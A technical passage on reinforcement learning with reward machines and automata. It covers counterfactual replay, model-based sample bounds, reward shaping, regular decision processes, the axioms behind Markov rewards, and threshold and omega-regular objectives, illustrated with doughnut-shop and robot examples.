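Ordinary Q-learning works on the product MDP, but it wastes information that the agent already has. The probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$ does not depend on the memory state, and the agent knows $\mu$ and $u$. It can therefore calculate the next memory state $\mu(\bar{m}, a, s')$ and the reward $u(s', \mu(\bar{m}, a, s'))$ that the same move would have produced from any other memory state $\bar{m}$. One real step yields up to $|M|$ training examples. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method "counterfactual experiences for reward machines" (CRM). In their example, a robot reaches the office before it has any coffee. With ordinary Q-learning, the robot learns only that the office is a bad place to look for coffee, while with CRM it also learns how to reach the office once it has the coffee.

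FairQCM, the version by Alamdari and colleagues, replays only a chosen subset of memory states, which helps when there are millions of them. It must choose the subset before the agent sees the outcome of its action. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and pays 50 with probability 1%, so buying one loses 0.5 on average. If the learner replays the purchase from memory state $\bar{m}$ only after a win, every example for $\bar{m}$ shows a profit of 49, and it learns to buy tickets in $\bar{m}$. If it picks $\bar{m}$ beforehand, wins make up about 1% of the examples, as they should. CRM avoids this bias because it replays every memory state after every step.

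With this precaution, the standard convergence proof for Q-learning carries over. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the table of estimates converges to the optimal values with probability 1 if $\gamma < 1$ and if, for every product state and action, the learning rates $\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \dots$ at its successive updates satisfy

$$0 \le \alpha_i < 1, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = \infty, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i^2 < \infty.$$

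The infinite sum of the learning rates lets an estimate recover from any starting value, and the finite sum of their squares makes random noise die out. Replayed updates count, so the agent doesn't have to actually visit every pair. A rate of $1/(i+1)$ at the $i$-th update meets the conditions, but a constant rate doesn't. The tabular experiments with CRM and FairQCM used constant rates of 0.5 and 0.1, respectively. This is common practice, but the theorem doesn't cover it or neural networks.

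### How much replay helps

Toro Icarte and colleagues ran the main early tests in 2022. In a small office grid with four tasks and 60 independent trials, CRM learned to do all the tasks optimally with far less experience than plain Q-learning on the product MDP needed. The gap was larger in a Minecraft-like grid with ten crafting tasks, where rewards are rarer.

They also tested a hierarchical method, which learns a separate policy for each arrow of the reward machine and a higher-level policy that picks the next arrow. It learned faster at first but often settled on a worse solution. For example, the policy for "get coffee" leads the agent to the nearest coffee machine, even when another one is closer to the office.

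Replay helped a simulated running robot learn one task but was of little use in another. In the first, the robot earned a reward for each lap between two points, with 1,000 steps per episode. By the end of training, it averaged nine laps per episode with CRM and about six with the hierarchical method, over 20 runs. Without replay, the same learning algorithm was no better than random after 30 million steps. In the second task, the robot had to pass a series of points in one direction and received a reward only at the last. A step near the start therefore earned no reward, whichever memory state it was replayed from. With CRM, the robot reached the last point in 120 steps in some runs, but not reliably, while with the hierarchical method it took fewer than 90.

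Alamdari and colleagues compared memories as well as learning methods. In the doughnut shop with five customers and 100 steps per episode, they trained each agent ten times for 1,000 episodes. All the agents used neural networks:

| Agent | What it remembers | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Full | all five counts | no |
| Min | each count minus the smallest | no |
| Reset | the counts, set back to zero whenever all are equal | no |
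| RNN | whatever its recurrent network learns to keep | no |
| FairQCM | all five counts | 32 other memories per step |

FairQCM reached the highest fairness scores. The recurrent network beat some of the agents with explicit memory and learned faster not to waste doughnuts. FairQCM also did best in a three-customer version that used a table instead of a network, and in the simulated bank, where it used the reduced memory.

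The comparison with Full is the cleanest because both agents store the same counts, but FairQCM trained on batches of 2,048 examples and Full on batches of 64, so FairQCM processed 32 times as much data at each update. The result supports the claim that replay reduces the amount of experience an agent needs in the environment. It doesn't show that replay reduces computation, and Toro Icarte and colleagues found that CRM took longer to run than the baseline.

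### Learning the environment only once

Replay copies each step to many memory states. A learner that builds a model of the environment can do without the copies, because the environment's transition probabilities are the same for all of them. Trapasso and colleagues use this in QR-Max, which they published in December 2025. Writing $q$ for the automaton's state, they split the transition probabilities of the product into

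$$P(s', q' \mid s, q, a) = P(s' \mid s, a)\; P(q' \mid q, s').$$

QR-Max estimates the two factors separately. It builds on R-Max, an older algorithm that treats every action it hasn't tested enough as if it led to the best possible return. The agent therefore tries such actions until it has enough data on them, then plans with what it has learned.

R-Max on the product MDP needs $m$ samples for each combination of environment state, automaton state and action, or $|S||Q||A|m$ in all. QR-Max needs

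$$N = |S||A|\,m_E + |S||Q|\,m_Q,$$

where $m_E$ and $m_Q$ are the numbers of samples for each environment transition and each automaton transition. A deterministic automaton always makes the same move, so $m_Q = 1$ is enough. On a grid of 225 cells with four actions, eight automaton states and 39 samples per environment transition, $N$ is 36,900, against 280,800 for R-Max.

Trapasso and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the number of steps on which QR-Max's policy is more than $\varepsilon$ worse than optimal is at most of the order of

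$$\frac{H N}{p} \log \frac{N}{\delta}, \qquad p = \frac{\varepsilon(1 - \gamma)}{2R_{\max}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $H$ is the number of steps after which discounting makes later rewards negligible. If the policy stays within the part of the problem that the agent knows, its estimates are accurate and the policy is nearly optimal. If the policy is not nearly optimal, it must have a chance of at least $p$ of reaching something unknown within $H$ steps. That can happen at most $N$ times before nothing unknown remains.

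The guarantee is far from the practice. For the same grid with $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and a maximum reward of 1, the formula in the proof asks for about 13 million samples of each environment transition. The experiments used 39. What they do show is how much splitting the model helps. This table gives the average number of training steps, over ten runs, before a policy performed as well as the optimal one as far as a statistical test could tell:

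| Task | QR-Max | QR-Max, automaton known | R-Max | Q-learning with replay, automaton known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter and coffee, 10 × 10 grid | 14,483 | 4,150 | 49,759 | 162,040 |
| Patrol, then deliver, 12 × 9 office | 24,222 | 3,125 | 272,080 | 225,140 |
| Patrol, then deliver, 15 × 15 office | 159,597 | 5,806 | 1,581,301 | 891,160 |
| Two coffee machines, 15 × 15 maze | 20,150 | 5,630 | 82,000 | 9,910,340 |

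In the columns without a known automaton, the agent observes the automaton's current state but has to learn how it changes. QR-Max needed 3 to 11 times fewer steps than R-Max. Knowing the automaton saved the most on the longest task, because the agent could work out the later stages before reaching them. In the maze, coffee from the nearer machine earns a reward of 1 and coffee from the other machine earns 1,000. Q-learning spent millions of steps on the nearer machine. That number probably depends heavily on how much the learner explores, so it is weaker evidence about replay than the other rows.

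All these grids have at most 225 cells. For continuous states, Trapasso and colleagues group similar states into buckets and apply the same method. This came close to the optimum in about 50 episodes, while a neural network needed more than 500. The guarantee then also requires the states in each bucket to be close together, which their grouping method makes likely but not certain.

### When the product is too large

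A correct product MDP can still be too large to solve. The five-customer shop has 32 combinations of who is at the counter and about 97 million sets of counts, so a complete table would have about 3.1 billion entries for each action. An agent using this table would visit most pairs of combination and counts at most once. A sign of this problem is a learning curve that stays flat while most of the table still holds its starting values.

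Replay can make this worse if it covers every memory state. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a maze in which the agent must find a treasure and return by the same path. One agent stored the path as a number in base 4, which has over a million possible values after ten steps. It failed in the larger mazes, and the researchers think its episodes ran out of computing time before the agent could finish. A version with replay was slower still because it had to update every combination of counter values, which made each step take longer and longer.

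Methods usually limit the number of replays by using only memories close to the real one. FairQCM adds one or two doughnuts to each customer's count, which gives $2^5 = 32$ alternatives. *About Time* (2025), which adds clocks to reward machines, replays only clock readings within a fixed distance of the true one, usually less than 5. Minimising the automaton first is better where it works, because it shrinks the problem without discarding any replays.

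### When the reward is too rare

If an automaton gives a reward only on acceptance, the agent has nothing to learn from until it has completed the task once by luck. Until then, it performs no better than a random agent, however long it trains. Brafman and colleagues noticed this problem in the case where only complete histories are rewarded. They handle such objectives by adding a "stop" action that ends the episode and triggers the reward, and remark that the reward then comes as a "surprise". One can check whether replay can help by counting the replayed steps that carry any reward; in the running robot's one-way task, almost none did.

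The automaton can supply intermediate rewards. Potential-based shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)$ to the reward for each step from $x$ to $x'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the product state that is 0 at terminal states. Over a complete run, the additions cancel except for the first term:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \bigl[\gamma \Phi(x_{t+1}) - \Phi(x_t)\bigr] = -\Phi(x_0).$$

Shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute $\Phi$ from the reward machine alone. They find the return the agent could get if it could choose each label freely, then change the sign. For the task of bringing coffee without stepping on decorations, with $\gamma = 0.9$, this gives $\Phi = -0.9$ before the robot has coffee and $-1$ afterwards. The robot earns an extra 0.09 for each step without coffee and 0.1 for each step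 with it. Stepping on a decoration also brings an immediate 0.9 or 1, but this is only the discounted total the robot would collect by waiting forever. In their experiments, shaping helped Q-learning and CRM on grids but didn't help in the continuous environments.

Another approach, hindsight replay, treats each attempt as if the agent had been trying to get where it ended up. *Do It for HER* (2026) combines this with replay over automaton states. The true goal is a pair $(s, q)$ in which $q$ is one move away from acceptance and $s$ triggers that move. The agent then still learns from failed attempts how to reach particular pairs.

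### When the memory is missing

An optimal policy for the product MDP needs the memory state as an input at every step. If the deployed system passes on only the environment state, or loses the memory in a restart, the policy may fail without any error message. Suppose the doughnut server restarts when A is two ahead, and the memory resets to gap 0. Either customer is an equally good choice at gap 0, so the server may well serve A and break the rule permanently. A simple test is to give the system two histories that end in the same environment state but require different actions, such as $a$ and $b$ in the doughnut shop. If it acts the same way after both, the memory isn't reaching the policy.

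*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) tested whether a recurrent network builds its own memory when none is supplied, using automata whose states the agent could not see. At each step, the agent picked the next symbol with probability one half, and otherwise the environment picked one at random. The agent earned a reward of 1 if the automaton ended in an accepting state. Allchin also trained a simple classifier to predict the automaton's state from the network's internal activity.

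The networks could represent the state perfectly when trained on it directly, but they often failed to learn it from reward alone. For the rule "the number of 1s is even", a basic learning algorithm achieved 0.66 of the best possible return, about the same as random play. A stronger algorithm, PPO, reached about 0.8, but the classifier still recovered less than half of what was recoverable. Potential-based shaping, which rewards progress, closed much of the gap, but computing the potential requires knowing the automaton.

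The hardest cases were permutation automata, in which no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. The automaton for "the gap is divisible by 3" is of this kind, but the one for rule 1 isn't, because the letter $a$ leads to failure both from +2 and from failure itself. The networks failed to learn the state for 86 of the 103 permutation automata that Allchin had held back for testing. This is probably because a network that loses track of the state can't recover, since no later symbol brings the right and wrong states together. Networks can fail on other automata too. Most of the failures came with low reward, but a few agents earned high rewards without having learned the state, so high reward in training doesn't prove that an agent has learned it. If the designer knows the automaton, it is safer to run it explicitly.

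### When the dynamics depend on history too

In a regular decision process, which Brafman and De Giacomo introduced in 2019, the environment's behaviour as well as the objective can depend on the past, as long as a finite automaton can track the relevant part. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, define one by a finite set of automaton states, a starting state, a deterministic rule that updates the state after each action and observation, and a probability distribution over the next observation for each automaton state and action. Rewards can be part of the observation. *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (2021) instead represents the transitions and rewards by automata with outputs, and *Regular Decision Processes for Grid Worlds* (2021) writes both as temporal-logic formulas and compiles them into automata.

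The product construction still works if we replace $P(s' \mid s, a)$ with $P(s' \mid s, m, a)$ throughout, and every step of the proof that histories and policies correspond still holds. *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* (2024) describes the process as Markov over its automaton states but not over its observations. The agent doesn't need to maintain probabilities over hidden states, unlike in a general partially observed problem, because the history determines the automaton state exactly.

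Replay needs more care here because it relied on the environment behaving the same way in every memory state. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) studies environments whose transition probabilities change permanently once a certain pattern has occurred. In its medical example, a patient's symptoms tend to get worse until the agent has visited four gene sites in the right order (the first site, the second, the first again, then the fourth), after which they tend to improve. An agent using Q-learning without memory was still in the first phase in 58% of its test episodes. An automaton for this pattern needs five states, one for each number of visits completed, and only the last belongs to the second phase. The agent can replay a step from the first phase in the other three first-phase states, but not in the last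 state, because it would then learn that symptoms keep getting worse after treatment and would have little reason to seek it. The set of valid states depends only on the current automaton state, so the agent can determine it before seeing the outcome.

QR-Max's split also fails here, because its estimate of $P(s' \mid s, a)$ would average over the phases. The agent would instead need a separate estimate for each group of automaton states with the same dynamics. With two phases, that doubles the environment part of $N$, which is still much better than keeping a separate estimate for every automaton state.

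Using either method therefore requires knowing whether the dynamics depend on the memory, which recorded data may not show. Murjani and Patel give an example with two actions, "wait" and "run". Waiting always produces a random signal, left or right. In one model, running later reproduces the first signal, and in the other, it produces another random one. An agent that always waits visits every automaton state, but its data fit both models equally well, however much it collects. A single run after a wait could distinguish the models. Murjani and Patel's algorithm finds such missing experiments by running the two candidate automata in parallel and searching for a reachable pair of states in which some action has different consequences. If the policy that collected the data never takes that action, the data cannot show whether replay is safe.

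## Utilities of a whole trajectory: when no memory is needed and when no finite memory is enough

Suppose the doughnut server earns 1 whenever A gets a doughnut and nothing whenever B does, with a discount factor of 0.9. The discounted return takes infinitely many values, so it is not value-regular, and no finite memory can track it. But the server can maximise it without any memory by serving A every time. Maximising the discounted return also requires no memory in any other MDP with a Markov reward.

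An agent that maximises a sum doesn't need to know the total so far, because the rewards it has already earned are the same whatever it does next and cancel when it compares its options. So the utility of a whole trajectory doesn't have to be trackable, as long as it is a sum of trackable rewards.

### Testing for a sum of trackable rewards

Let $U$ now give a value to every run, written as an infinite string of (action, next state) letters. Fix a discount factor $\gamma$ and an infinite string $w_0$ as a reference continuation. For a history $h$ of length $|h|$ and any infinite continuation $w$, define

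$$N_h(w) = \gamma^{-|h|}\,\bigl[U(hw) - U(hw_0)\bigr].$$

The subtraction removes what $h$ contributes by itself, and the factor in front undoes the discounting. The result is how much better $w$ is than $w_0$, measured from the end of $h$.

We can derive the following test, which does not come from a published paper. It applies to any utility $U$ that is continuous in the prefix, meaning that the effect of changing a run after step $n$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Some finite reward machine with discount factor $\gamma$ reproduces $U$ up to a constant if and only if there are finitely many different functions $N_h$.

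Suppose first that such a machine exists. Let $V_q(w)$ be the return it gives on $w$ when it starts in state $q$. If $h$ leads to $q$, then $U(hw)$ is a constant, plus the rewards during $h$, plus $\gamma^{|h|} V_q(w)$. Hence $N_h(w) = V_q(w) - V_q(w_0)$, which depends on $h$ only through $q$, so there are at most as many functions $N_h$ as machine states.

For the converse, use the functions themselves as the machine's states. The next state after a letter $a$ depends only on the current state and $a$, because

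$$N_{ha}(w) = \gamma^{-1}\bigl[N_h(aw) - N_h(aw_0)\bigr].$$

Let the reward for reading $a$ in state $N_h$ be $N_h(aw_0)$. On a run $a_1 a_2 \dots$, write $h_t$ for the first $t$ letters. The discounted rewards telescope, which means that neighbouring terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t N_{h_t}(a_{t+1}w_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \bigl[U(h_{t+1}w_0) - U(h_t w_0)\bigr] = U(h_n w_0) - U(w_0).$$

Because $U$ is continuous, $U(h_n w_0)$ approaches the utility of the run as $n$ grows. The return is therefore the run's utility minus the constant $U(w_0)$, which does not affect which policy is best.

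The number of functions is also the minimum number of machine states, and it does not depend on $w_0$. If $N_h$ depends only on the last state of $h$, the reward is an ordinary $R(s, a, s')$ and the agent needs no added memory. When some strings cannot occur, we can choose a separate feasible reference continuation for each environment state, and the sum still telescopes.

For episodes that end, we can take $w_0$ to be the empty string and set $\gamma = 1$, which gives $N_h(w) = U(hw) - U(h)$. Every value-regular utility then passes, because continuation-equivalent histories have the same $N_h$. Some utilities with infinitely many values pass too:

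| Utility of a finished doughnut episode | What $N_h$ depends on | Different functions |
|---|---|---|
| A's count | nothing | 1 |
| 1 if A's count is even, otherwise 0 | whether A's count is even | 2 |
| number of switches between customers | who was served last, if anyone | 3 |
| the smaller of the two counts | A's count minus B's | infinitely many |
| the square of A's count | A's count | infinitely many |

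A utility can fail the test and still have a simple optimal policy, as the last row shows. If A has had $n$ doughnuts and $w$ contains $\alpha$ more, then $N_h(w) = 2n\alpha + \alpha^2$, which is a different function for each $n$, so no finite machine can translate this utility exactly into rewards. The best policy is still to serve A every time.

Haskell's construction from preferences is the most similar published construction, but it merges fewer histories because it separates two histories whenever one makes every plan more satisfying. The functions $N_h$ ignore such a difference if it is the same for all plans.

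### The axioms behind a Markov reward

According to the reward hypothesis of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some number that the agent receives. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for this to be true. They describe a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories, and they need five axioms:

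1. Completeness: the agent can compare any two distributions, though it may be indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $B$ as $C$, then $A$ is at least as good as $C$.
3. Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
4. Continuity: if $B$ lies between $A$ and $C$, some lottery over $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.
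5. Temporal $\gamma$-indifference: putting a transition $t$ in front of two options multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ from 0 to 1.

The first four are the classical axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee a utility function $u$ on histories such that the agent prefers whichever distribution has the higher expected utility. In terms of $u$, the fifth axiom is

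$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\bigl[u(A) - u(B)\bigr].$$

Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward $r$ gives $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$. We can derive the reward from the axioms by setting $u$ to 0 on the empty history, taking $B$ to be the empty history, and letting $r(t)$ be the utility of $t$ alone. The discount factor $\gamma(t)$ may differ between transitions, so the result covers both tasks that end and tasks that continue.

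A history-dependent agent that maximises expected utility breaks only the fifth axiom. Suppose a server has two doughnuts and wants to give one each to customers $a$ and $b$, so $u(ab) = u(ba) = 1$ and $u(aa) = u(bb) = 0$. The server prefers $b$ after serving $a$, and $a$ after serving $b$. Multiplying by a nonnegative factor cannot reverse a fixed preference between $a$ and $b$, so it cannot produce both of these preferences.

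The first four axioms alone are enough for a reward that depends on history. Bowling and colleagues define this reward as $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$, the telescoping reward with an empty reference continuation, and note that computing it can require remembering the entire past. In an appendix, they suggest a weaker fifth axiom that needs to hold only after a finite-state machine has enlarged the state. They don't work out which preferences would satisfy it, but for a fixed discount factor, one can determine this by counting the functions $N_h$.

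Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had earlier split the requirement into stages. Their memorylessness axiom rules out any effect of a shared past on the choice between two futures that start in the same state. Together with the four classical axioms, it gives each transition a reward $r(t)$ and a positive multiplier $m(t)$ on everything that follows:

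$$u(t \cdot \tau) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(\tau).$$

An ordinary sum of rewards, in which every multiplier is 1, requires a stronger axiom called additivity, which implies that the agent can optimise separate parts of a trajectory independently. A still stronger axiom covers goals for which only the start and end states matter. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess and freestyle swimming as examples, in contrast to gymnastics, where the whole performance counts.

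Even simple utilities can need these multipliers. Suppose each doughnut brings A half as much satisfaction as the one before, so that $n$ doughnuts are worth $1 - 0.5^n$ in total. No fixed discount factor reproduces this, because the stakes must halve after a doughnut for A and stay the same after one for B. With $r(a) = m(a) = 0.5$, $r(b) = 0$ and $m(b) = 1$, the formula works without any memory, and $aaa$ gets $0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875$. To cover such cases, the test can treat two functions $N_h$ as the same if one is a positive multiple of the other. The telescoping proof still works, with a multiplier on each transition of the machine.

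### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

A Markov reward can always express a goal that consists of one deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out, the designer can give a reward of +1 for each action that follows the policy and −1 for any other. Difficulties start when several policies are acceptable, or when the designer also wants to rank the bad ones.

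*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of trajectories of fixed length. It proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Always going north is acceptable, and so is always going east, but going north in some cells and east in others is not.

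A task with two states shows why this fails. Suppose the agent alternates between a left and a right state whatever it does, starting on the left, and has two actions in each. The task is to use a different action in each state. Let $V_{xy}$ be the return from using action $x$ on the left and $y$ on the right. For any Markov rewards $r_L$ and $r_R$,

$$V_{xy} = \frac{r_L(x) + \gamma\, r_R(y)}{1 - \gamma^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V_{12} + V_{21} = V_{11} + V_{22}.$$

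The returns of the two acceptable policies always add up to the same total as the returns of the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies cannot both be better than both of the others. If the memory stores the previous action, the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the current action differs from it, and both acceptable policies then have higher returns than either of the others. On the grid, the memory stores the previous direction and the agent is rewarded for repeating it.

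Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for checking whether a Markov reward is enough for a task in a known environment. Given a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm computes how often each policy visits each state, discounting later visits. Each policy's return is then a linear function of the unknown rewards. The algorithm solves a linear program for rewards that give all acceptable policies the same return and make them better, by the largest possible margin, than every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state. If that margin is positive, the solution is a suitable reward function, and otherwise none exists.

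Abel and colleagues tested how often such failures occur by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of some small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward, and such sets became more common as the policies within a set became less alike. Some tasks also have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single reward function that works in all of them.

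Goals with several parts can also make a finite memory insufficient. Bowling and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Pitis, Bailey and Ba that no single scalar objective can capture some multi-objective problems. For example, suppose a shop discounts profit by 0.9 per step and goodwill by 0.5, and adds the two sums. If we apply the test with $\gamma = 0.9$, goodwill has weight $(5/9)^{|h|}$ relative to profit after the history $h$, so $N_h$ is different for every history length and the agent needs an unbounded step counter. In practice, it could stop counting after ten steps, when goodwill's weight has dropped below 0.3% of profit's.

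Subramani and colleagues, building on earlier results by Abel's group and by Skalse and Abate (2023), find that with either Markov rewards or reward machines, a tiny change to a policy can change its score only by a tiny amount. Temporal logic and long-run average reward don't have this restriction. For example, if the objective is "serve B at least once", a server that picks B with probability 0.001 at each step succeeds with probability 1, while one that never picks B always fails. No discounted reward machine can reproduce that jump, however many states it has.

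Subramani and colleagues also prove that any utility on runs is equivalent to some function of a single discounted Markov return. They choose rewards so that the return encodes the entire run. In the doughnut shop, give a reward of 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, with $\gamma = 1/3$. The return is at least 1 if the first doughnut goes to A and at most 0.5 if it goes to B. We can recover the recipient of each later doughnut from the rest of the return in the same way. A function of the return can therefore need any amount of memory, even though the return itself needs none.

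### Whether added memory is a repair

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest adding information about the past to the state when preferences are not Markov. On this view, these failures lie in the description of the state, not in the idea of reward. The argument works well for a designer who already has a utility on histories and knows that a small machine can track the rewards. It is a weaker defence of the reward hypothesis, because unlimited memory makes every utility on histories Markov, and the hypothesis then rules out little.

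Memory also repairs only violations of the fifth axiom. As Bowling and colleagues show, an agent that maximises one quantity subject to a limit on the expected value of another can violate independence and continuity. Suppose a shop wants the highest expected profit with at most 0.5 expected complaints. Plan X brings a profit of 10 and one complaint, plan Y a profit of 2 and no complaints, and plan Z neither profit nor complaints. Y is better than X, because X breaks the limit. But a coin flip between X and Z brings an expected profit of 5 and stays within the limit, while a coin flip between Y and Z brings only 1. Mixing in Z reverses the preference, which violates independence, and the shop could not prevent this by storing any part of the history.

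Aversion to risk is a less clear case. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to receive another 0 or 1. Its score is the average total minus four times the variance of the total. Without memory, its best policy is to always choose 1, which scores 0.5. If it remembers the first reward, it can choose the opposite, always finish with a total of 1, and score 1. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and recommend a larger state, which does produce the best policy here. However, the score also violates independence. A certain total of 1 is better than a certain 0, so independence requires a coin flip between them to be better than a certain 0 too, but the flip scores −0.5 and the certain 0 scores 0. No reward on any enlarged state can therefore reproduce the agent's complete ranking.

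When a goal violates continuity, a designer can use a reward with more than one component instead of adding memory. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops the continuity axiom but keeps memorylessness, so the agent still doesn't have to remember anything about the past. The reward becomes a list of numbers in order of priority, and the multiplier on future rewards becomes a matrix. A lower priority matters only when all higher ones are tied, which suits a designer for whom no profit could justify even a slightly higher chance of a fatal accident.

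*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues more generally that a Markov reward can only express goals that satisfy all five axioms, so anyone who writes one down should ask whether each axiom is appropriate. Completeness, for example, excludes goals whose parts are incomparable, and more memory would not help with those either.

Memory also has a practical drawback. If it stores past rewards, the agent has to keep observing rewards after training, even if it has stopped learning. Vamplew and Foale (2026) say in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* that earlier work had overlooked this requirement. It is easy to meet in a video game, but a robot may train in a laboratory where motion sensors and thermal cameras measure its rewards, and then work in a building that has neither.

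Their example has two objectives, and the score is the smaller of the two totals. The agent first receives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, then chooses which objective gets another 4. An agent with memory always scores 4, while one without it picks the wrong objective half the time and averages 2. Replacing the missing reward with a learned prediction doesn't help, because the prediction is the average, (2, 2), in both cases. If the agent could also start with an action that leads to a guaranteed (3, 3), it should take that action only if it can't observe its rewards. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend training the agent with the same reward information it will have when deployed. The same advice applies to an automaton that reads labels, since a coffee robot, for example, can't use its memory of requests if the deployed version can't detect them.

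### Asking whether the discounted sum reaches a threshold

A threshold is one of the simplest functions of a return. Let $U$ be 1 if the discounted sum of a run is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Bouyer, Randour and Vandenhove (2023) proved in *Characterizing Omega-Regularity through Finite-Memory Determinacy of Games on Infinite Graphs* that, when rewards can be any integer from $-k$ to $k$, histories fall into finitely many continuation-equivalence classes for this objective if and only if $k < 1/\gamma - 1$ or $\gamma = 1/n$ for some whole number $n$.

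To see why, divide the discounted sum so far by $\gamma^t$, where $t$ is the number of rewards received. Call the result the balance. (Bouyer and colleagues call it the gap, but it has nothing to do with the gap between doughnut counts.) It starts at 0, and a reward of $c$ changes it to

$$\text{balance}' = \frac{\text{balance} + c}{\gamma}.$$

Future rewards, measured on the same scale as the balance, can add or subtract at most $k/(1-\gamma)$. The run is therefore certain to succeed if the balance is at least $k/(1-\gamma)$ and certain to fail if it is below $-k/(1-\gamma)$. Otherwise, the outcome depends on future rewards.

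When $k < 1/\gamma - 1$, the first non-zero reward settles the outcome because later rewards are too small and too heavily discounted to reverse it. For example, with $\gamma = 0.3$ and $k = 2$, a first reward of 1 makes the balance about 3.33, and later rewards can subtract at most 2.86. Three classes are enough: undecided, certain success and certain failure.

When $\gamma = 1/n$, the update multiplies an integer by $n$, so the balance is always an integer and only finitely many open values exist. For $\gamma = 1/2$ and $k = 2$, the update is $2(\text{balance} + c)$ and the limits are −4 and 4. Starting from 0 and working out each new balance in turn gives six states:

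| Balance | $c = -2$ | $c = -1$ | $c = 0$ | $c = 1$ | $c = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | success |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | success | success | success |
| −2 | failure | failure | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| −4 | failure | failure | failure | failure | −4 |

Success and failure are permanent. At a balance of −4, the run can still succeed, but only if every later reward is 2. A run has a discounted sum of at least 0 exactly when it never enters the failure state, so the agent must maximise the probability of avoiding that state. This is a standard problem over pairs of environment state and balance, but it cannot be a discounted one, because $U$ is not continuous in the prefix. If every other reward is 0, a single reward of −1 changes $U$ from 1 to 0 no matter how late it comes.

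With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same construction never ends. Take $k = 1$ and a first reward of 1. Each update multiplies by 100/99, so the balance becomes 100/99. Every later update adds another factor of 99 to the denominator. This factor never cancels, because 100 and 99 share no factor and adding an integer doesn't change the denominator. After $t$ steps the denominator in lowest terms is $99^t$, so the balance never repeats. The balance can also stay between the limits of −100 and 100 forever. If the next reward is −1 whenever the balance is positive and 1 whenever it is negative, the balance stays between about −1.02 and 1.02.

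Histories with different open balances belong to different classes. The discounted sum of future rewards can be any number between −100 and 100. So if one history has open balance $y$ and another has a smaller one, some continuation adds exactly $-y$, which brings the first history to 0, which counts as success, and leaves the second below 0. There are therefore infinitely many classes, and no finite memory is enough to decide the threshold exactly. Maximising the expected discounted sum of the same rewards, with the same $\gamma$, requires no added memory.

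Unless all rewards are 0, both conditions that make the number of classes finite require $\gamma$ to be at most 1/2. Discount factors in practice are usually much closer to 1, so an exact threshold will almost always need unlimited memory. A designer can instead approximate the threshold by rounding the balance after each update. Later rounding errors affect the discounted sum less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $k = 1$ and rounding to the nearest 0.001, the errors add up to less than 0.05 over the whole run. About 200,000 memory states are then enough to classify correctly every run whose discounted sum is at least 0.05 away from 0.

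## Objectives over infinite runs

When a task never ends, the objective is a set of acceptable runs. For example, a patrol robot's run might be acceptable if the robot keeps returning to its charger. A policy's score is the probability that it produces an acceptable run. For many such sets, a finite automaton can still supply the memory, but it needs a different acceptance condition. Turning the objective into rewards is much harder than for values of finite histories.

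### Automata that never stop reading

A DFA accepts or rejects a string when the string ends, but an infinite run has no end, so acceptance has to depend on which states the automaton visits infinitely often. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) uses deterministic Rabin automata. These have states and transitions like a DFA's, plus a list of pairs $(A_i, R_i)$ of sets of states. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, it visits some state in $A_i$ infinitely often and visits the states in $R_i$ only finitely often. A set of runs is omega-regular if some deterministic Rabin automaton accepts exactly those runs.

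Parity automata accept the same sets and are often easier to write down. Each transition has a whole-number priority, and the automaton accepts if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even.

| Objective | Automaton states | Priorities |
|---|---|---|
| visit the charger infinitely often | one | 2 for a step to the charger, 1 for any other |
| from some point on, stay at the charger | one | 0 for a step at the charger, 1 for any other |
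| visit the petrol station exactly once | no visit, one visit, more | 0 for a step within "one visit", 1 for any other |
| keep to rule 1 forever | the six states of its DFA | 0 before failure, 1 from then on |
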